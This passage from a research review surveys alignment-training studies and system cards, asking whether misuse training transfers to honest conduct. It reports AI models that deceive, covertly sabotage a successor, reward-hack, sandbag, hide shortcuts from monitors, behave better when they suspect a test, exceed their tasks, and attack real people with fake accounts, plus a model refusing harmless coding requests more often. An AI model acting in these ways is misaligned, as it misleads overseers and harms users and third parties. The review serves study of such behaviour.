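The study also gives evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from good conduct to resisting misuse. Before each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to play a particular role. One role called for inaccurate and overconfident medical guidance, another for mental-health responses that OpenAI's rules forbid, and a third for careful, safety-conscious medical guidance. The table gives average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations.

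| Role in the instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical role lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The harmful mental-health role had almost no effect on the trait-trained model. Both models responded about equally to the helpful role, so the training had not just taught the model to ignore instructions.

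This is encouraging for developers who want one kind of training to make models both more honest and more resistant to misuse, but it is not a demanding test of jailbreak resistance. The roles were fixed instructions, and nobody searched for prompts that would defeat the trait-trained model specifically. The training data also included health conversations and misleading framing, so the model had been trained on fairly similar material.

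Even if training a model to behave well also makes it resist misuse, training it to resist misuse won't necessarily make it behave well. A model that cares about giving patients accurate information has a reason to reject an instruction to mislead them. But a model can learn to reject such instructions without learning to care about accuracy, and it may then mislead patients without being told to.

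Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested resistance to harmful fine-tuning. They trained the trait-trained model and a comparison model on bad medical advice, which usually causes emergent misalignment. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. On questions about the models' goals and preferences, the scores fell by 0.07 and 0.46. The trait-trained model did learn the bad medical advice, since its score on HealthBench, a medical evaluation, fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the comparison model's.

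However, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, while the baseline in the other experiments had received as much as the trait-trained model. The difference here could come from the rewards for good traits, or from reinforcement learning in general, if a long run of it makes a model's existing behaviour harder to change. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from their results, but fine-tuning the usual baseline on the same medical advice would distinguish the two explanations.

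### Whether alignment tests measure one trait

If a single broad disposition controlled deception, reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests, models that did well on one test should do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this pattern in 13 OpenAI models released between o3 and GPT-5.5, using 33 alignment evaluations. The rank correlation between pairs of evaluations averaged 0.107. When they randomly shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the relationship is probably real, but it is weak.

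They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of evaluations that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The best combination accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores. This is more than such a low average correlation might suggest. If every pair of the $n$ = 33 evaluations had the same correlation $\rho$ = 0.107, the share would be

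$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}=\frac{1+32\times 0.107}{33}\approx 13\%$$

The observed share is higher because the correlations were uneven. Some of this unevenness is chance, which is why even shuffled scores exceed 13%. But some evaluations, such as two tests of sycophancy, were closely correlated, while others, such as EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, were not strongly correlated even though both measure reward hacking.

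General ability could produce this pattern, since newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had better safety training. When the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the best combination still accounted for 28.8% of the variance. It also partly predicted results on evaluations left out of it. For each evaluation, the researchers built the combination from the other 32 and compared its ranking of the models with their ranking on the one left out. The average correlation was 0.288, or 0.165 after adjusting for ability.

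The most relevant link for misuse training would be between jailbreak and deception scores. The 33 evaluations included StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and several tests of deception. The discussion of results in the paper's appendix mentions no notable link between them. The evaluations it lists as closely associated with the main combination include deception, factual accuracy and harmful sycophancy, but not StrongREJECT. These are only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that resistance to misuse is a separate trait. The near-zero correlations that Eshuijs and colleagues found between jailbreak resistance and exploitation of users also suggest this.

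Thirteen models from one company are a small sample, and a correlation between models would not show that training one behaviour changes another. Still, the results fit the weaker version of the shared-trait argument, in which several related traits overlap, better than the idea of one general disposition.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

The OpenAI experiment rewarded good conduct without first explaining the traits to the model. Other researchers have first explained the traits in a stage called midtraining, between pretraining and post-training, in which the model learns from documents about how it should behave. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, used documents about Claude's constitution.

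In the Anthropic study *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used a toy example to show why this might affect generalisation. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from valuing American things, or simply from a taste in cheese. Before the fine-tuning, they trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. After the fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political positions.

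Refusal training has the same ambiguity, since a refusal could come from a list of forbidden topics or from concern about harm. If training on documents can determine which explanation a model learns, training on the same refusals might generalize more broadly. Li and colleagues tried the method on agentic misalignment but did not test it with refusals. Their specification explained, among other things, why fear of replacement can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then on single-turn chats in which the assistant followed it.

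Training on both the documents and the chat examples reduced misconduct in the staged scenarios from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on chat examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the examples alone worked nearly as well as the two together. With enough examples, however, fine-tuning with reasoning matched the combined training in one model, so the documents may matter less when a developer can do a great deal of further training.

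Explaining the values behind the rules also discouraged excuses like the one Khursheed and colleagues saw when a model dismissed a shiv as a small weapon. When the specification contained only rules, one Qwen model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values reduced it to 2%.

OpenAI had less success in an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in difficult situations, such as an AI monitor that decides to be honest. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other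 reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, with the one trained on good examples highest. The harm from the bad examples tended to fade during the later reasoning training. In chat evaluations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved similarly, and as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment of any kind may have made the subject more prominent to the model. In tests of the copies as agents, which included covert rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

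These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's. Li and colleagues found that documents work mainly in combination with examples of good conduct, which OpenAI deliberately left out. The documents were also different: OpenAI used stories and reports about AIs in general, while Li and colleagues explained one specification in detail. The fading is still a concern, though, because released models go through a lot of reasoning training.

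A team at Google DeepMind applied both stages to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Fine-tuning on chat examples of good traits improved the model's behaviour on four safety tests, including agentic misalignment and a conversation in which a "patient" tries to get the model to endorse delusions. Midtraining helped on most of them. But the team spent weeks without getting any benefit from midtraining, and early versions of the model could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Some also lost general abilities. A model that can no longer use its tools can look as if it is refusing to misuse them, so the researchers had to distinguish lost abilities from good behaviour.

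The effects of midtraining can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Li and colleagues' experiment with some fine-tuning examples that contradicted the specification. Without such examples, a Qwen model misbehaved in 6% of trials. The rate rose to 31% when 2% of the examples showed bad conduct, and to 67% when 20% did, the same as before any of this training. The midtraining documents still helped when 2% of the examples were bad, since a copy of the model trained without them misbehaved in 65% of trials. A second Qwen model deteriorated more slowly.

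Baines and colleagues found the same weakness in an invented setting where an AI assigns trading runs to competing crews. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a fair-allocation charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter and cost conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they changed 164 of the assignments to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

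Coding tasks that reward an occasional false pass could have a similar effect to those 164 assignments. The experiment used written examples rather than rewards. But when the researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning, the documents had much less influence than they did with supervised fine-tuning, even though the training tasks contained no conflicting cases. A developer might not notice the problem by talking to the model. After the 164 changes, the large model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it usually chose the cheaper crew.

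## Training against covert behaviour and records of released models

Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded fifteen traits, only some of which concern honesty. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on an earlier experiment that targeted only deception. Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how they trained two reasoning models not to take covert actions. These are acts, such as lying or sabotage, that a model hides from its users or developers.

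The result is a useful comparison for misuse training, which could reduce deception only indirectly. The researchers began with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had already released after a good deal of alignment training. Whatever refusal training these models had received had not eliminated covert behaviour. In tests that gave them a reason to deceive, o3 still acted covertly 13.0% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%.

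### Learning rules against deception

The researchers used deliberative alignment, OpenAI's technique for teaching a model to cite and apply written rules. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, Hobbhahn (2025) says the rules run from half a page to a page. The first forbids lying and strategic deception. Others cover what to do when goals conflict, and require the model to err on the side of caution and not to rationalise.

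The researchers first put these rules in the prompt and sampled the model's responses to practice tasks. They kept the responses in which the model both acted honestly and reasoned about the rules. They then fine-tuned the model on those responses with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it had to recall them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on similar tasks and scored only the model's actions, because scoring its reasoning might teach it to write whatever reasoning earns a high score.

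The practice tasks covered one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. In each main task, the model could not both obey the rule and finish the work. In a simple version, the model might be asked to summarise sales figures that are only in a file it must not open. The right response is to stop and report the conflict, as the programmer's coding agent should have done when its general solutions failed.

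A model could earn full reward on such tasks by declining everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that the model could finish honestly. They also tested the tasks with a "saint" agent, told to never cheat or lie, and a "devil" agent, told to always cheat or lie. If either agent got unexpected results, the task might be confusing or impossible.

### Results on other kinds of deception

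After training, the models almost never broke rules secretly on the practice tasks. The researchers then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the practice tasks in both setting and type of misconduct. These covered sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), among other things. One set came from cases in which a model had deceived people in real use.

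| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models. The training transferred strongly from one form of deception to others, and Hobbhahn said the result was somewhat better than he had expected. In most cases the models also cited the right rule as their reason for being honest.

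The researchers counted an action as covert only if the model's reasoning plainly showed an intention to deceive. About six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind each suspected case. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser standard would roughly double all the rates, but the fall in covert actions would still be very large.

In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules, and sometimes cited them and lied anyway. Very rarely, a model invented a rule, as when one reasoned that the first principle required it to lie, and then did so. Before the training, Hobbhahn noticed a milder form of this in o3, which seemed to know that it shouldn't lie but looked for a reason to treat the current task as an exception. He suspects that rewarding a model for finishing tasks also rewards this kind of motivated reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues later saw similar excuses in models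 they rewarded for breaking their own rules.

### Whether the models recognised the tests

A model could have done well on all 26 evaluations by learning to be honest or by learning to spot tests of honesty. The second row of the table gives some reason to worry about the latter, because references to being tested became more common in both models' reasoning after the training. The count is conservative, since it includes only clear references to a test of alignment or honesty and leaves out vaguer remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation.

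To find out whether this awareness affected o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning. When they removed mentions of a test and had the model continue until they had versions with no sign of awareness, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. They also inserted the idea of a test into reasoning that lacked it, and covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So awareness made o3 behave better, though it still deceived quite often when it suspected a test.

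A rough calculation suggests that stated awareness of being tested explains only part of the improvement. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of cases. Even if it would otherwise have deceived in all of those cases, that accounts for 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall in deception. If it would have deceived in 24% of them, as in the editing experiment, the figure is about one point. For o4-mini, the extreme assumption of deception in all such cases accounts for 5.5 of 8.4 points. These figures exclude any awareness the models didn't write down, and nobody knows how much of that there was.

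The anti-scheming training was not the main source of evaluation awareness either. OpenAI also ran a long reinforcement learning experiment aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Between an early and a late version of that model, the share of reasoning that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly before Hobbhahn's talk, reached 54% on the same conservative measure. Hobbhahn said he no longer knew how to interpret that model's results.

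### Hidden goals and later training

In another test, before the anti-scheming training, the researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor called "GPT-5", to which it had no real access. Learning this hidden goal also made the model much more likely to act covertly in unrelated situations, which supports the idea that different forms of deception have something in common inside the model.

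The anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the goal. The model tried to sabotage GPT-5 less often, and when it did, it was usually open about it. In one case it announced the sabotage, carried it out, and then emailed people to make sure they knew. But when the researchers searched further, they still found situations where it returned to secret sabotage.

They also checked whether the honesty would last through more training. They gave an anti-scheming version of o4-mini further reinforcement learning, much of it in coding, using over 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. It cited the rules in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%, and began to treat them a little more like suggestions. This is better than the results on Khursheed and colleagues' coding tasks, but those tasks all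 rewarded cheating.

Apollo Research acknowledges the study's limits. The model with the hidden goal had not learned to resist the training, unlike some of the sleeper agents, and Hobbhahn calls his experiment the easy case. The tests were short, often five to ten steps, and measured covert actions as a stand-in for scheming because the models did not pursue hidden goals consistently over long periods. The researchers concluded that the method, as studied, would not be sufficient for future models.

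### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Hobbhahn thinks that if a task rewards cheating and a second grader penalises lying about it, a model under enough pressure will learn to cheat in ways the second grader misses. Google has since described an accident that produced a similar result.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without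 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for hacking words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The penalty probably caused the model to mention a smaller share of its shortcuts, because in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before.

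This matters for any experiment that measures deception by reading a model's reasoning. If misuse training appeared to halve deception on such a measure, the model might be deceiving people less, or it might only be mentioning deception less in its reasoning. Researchers can check by scoring actions separately, for example by looking for code that special-cases the tests. The problem partly affects the anti-scheming study, because its strict count required a stated intention to deceive and its fine-tuning selected for certain kinds of reasoning. The looser count gives some reassurance, because it would have fallen much less if the model had only stopped stating its intentions.

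### Newer models that expect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. This is much higher than the percentages for o3, but the figures are not directly comparable, because considering that a test is possible is a lower bar than stating that one is under way. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

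When a model suspects a test in 96% of trials, researchers can no longer learn much by comparing those trials with the rest. Only about 40 of every 1,000 trials would be free of suspicion, and if the model misbehaved in 3% of those, researchers would have about one example to study. They have to deliberately change the model's beliefs about whether it is being tested, as Apollo and OpenAI did with o3, or build tests that the model mistakes for real work.

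Anthropic uses a different measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these percentages don't show which way the choices went or how different the model's behaviour would have been without that awareness.

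One small experiment suggests that the difference can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. Cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But a developer who compared the two models only with the line present would have seen cheating fall by 46 percentage points, twice the 23-point fall without it.

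Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

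The difference may depend on what a model thinks the test rewards. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, while a model in a hacking exercise may treat everyone it meets as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Good behaviour from a suspicious model should be interpreted more cautiously. Newer models did better in this investigation, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation.

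### Misuse and misconduct in system cards

System cards offer a rough check on whether a model's resistance to misuse and its own conduct improve together. The table uses Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

| Comparison | Jailbreaks and other misuse | Misbehaviour that no user requested |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 | Better overall, and much more reliable at refusing malicious coding requests, but slightly worse against prefilling and harmful system prompts | Much less sycophancy and invention of facts, and less risky behaviour on the model's own initiative |
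| Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 | As good or better with coding and computer tools, with the largest gains against prompt injection | Better on a variety of measures in Anthropic's automated audit |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. A system prompt is the background instruction that comes before a conversation.

Both models improved overall on both misuse resistance and deception, as the transfer argument predicts. But Sonnet 5 became much less sycophantic while becoming slightly easier to misuse through prefilling. In Gautam and colleagues' controlled experiment, training against sycophancy made a model more resistant to prefilling. Either whatever reduced Sonnet 5's sycophancy did not give it the same protection, or something else in its training outweighed the benefit.

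Some of the improvement may also have come with unwanted caution. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. It was also more aware of being tested.

In the best recent comparison of reward hacking, done outside the AI companies, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. The benchmark is still in development. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that also found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

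A closer look at Fable 5.2's answers was less encouraging. Graders had marked some answers as cheating, but the model's account of its solution made this look like the graders' mistake. The account was false, because it gave numbers slightly different from those in the code, and the difference mattered. The model also exploited known scoring flaws in a separate programming task. The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. So cheating and lying about the result did not clearly fall together, though one might expect them to. In July 2026, Apollo Research also reported that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards, although visible misbehaviour has been falling.

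### Changes that happen together

Because developers change many parts of training between releases, scores for misuse and misconduct could improve together without any transfer from one to the other. After the cybersecurity incidents, for example, Anthropic announced renewed efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour, while also expanding its alignment training. If the next Claude model cheats less, its system card won't show which change was responsible, or whether jailbreak training helped.

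A product's resistance to misuse can also change without any change to the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the two products differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive for Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A user who wanted help with a weapon would probably get further with Mythos. But the same network writes the code in both products, so the difference in safeguards gives no reason to expect one to special-case a programmer's tests more often than the other. A jailbreak score is evidence about transfer only if the model is tested without these outside safeguards.

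The tests change between releases. Anthropic used an updated evaluation of harmful influence campaigns for Opus 5, and a developer may also replace a honeypot that models have learned to recognise. Scores can then improve because a test is easier or worsen because it is more realistic. Anthropic acknowledges that the most concerning behaviour is still hard to find before release. The card for Sonnet 5 ranked the Mythos models above Sonnet 5 on alignment, yet a Mythos model attacked people outside its test.

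### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says the problem was safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

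OpenAI's years of training models to refuse harmful requests did not prevent this outcome. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that a developer cannot count on misuse training to keep deception at an acceptable level, though the model might have been even more deceptive without it. The model was also meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Training for this could have made it more inclined to finish tasks by any means, and longer tasks give a model more chances to exceed its instructions.

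The decision also shows a problem with studying only released models, because a model that fails badly enough on deception may never be released. Suppose a company scores many models out of 100 on jailbreak resistance and on honesty, and the two scores are unrelated. If it releases only models whose scores add up to at least 150, a released model that scores 60 on one must score at least 90 on the other. Better jailbreak resistance would then appear to go with worse honesty among the released models. If the company instead requires at least 90 on each, the released models will all have similar scores, and even a real connection will be hard to see. Such selection could have affected the weak correlations that Jagadeesh and colleagues found among 13 released OpenAI models.
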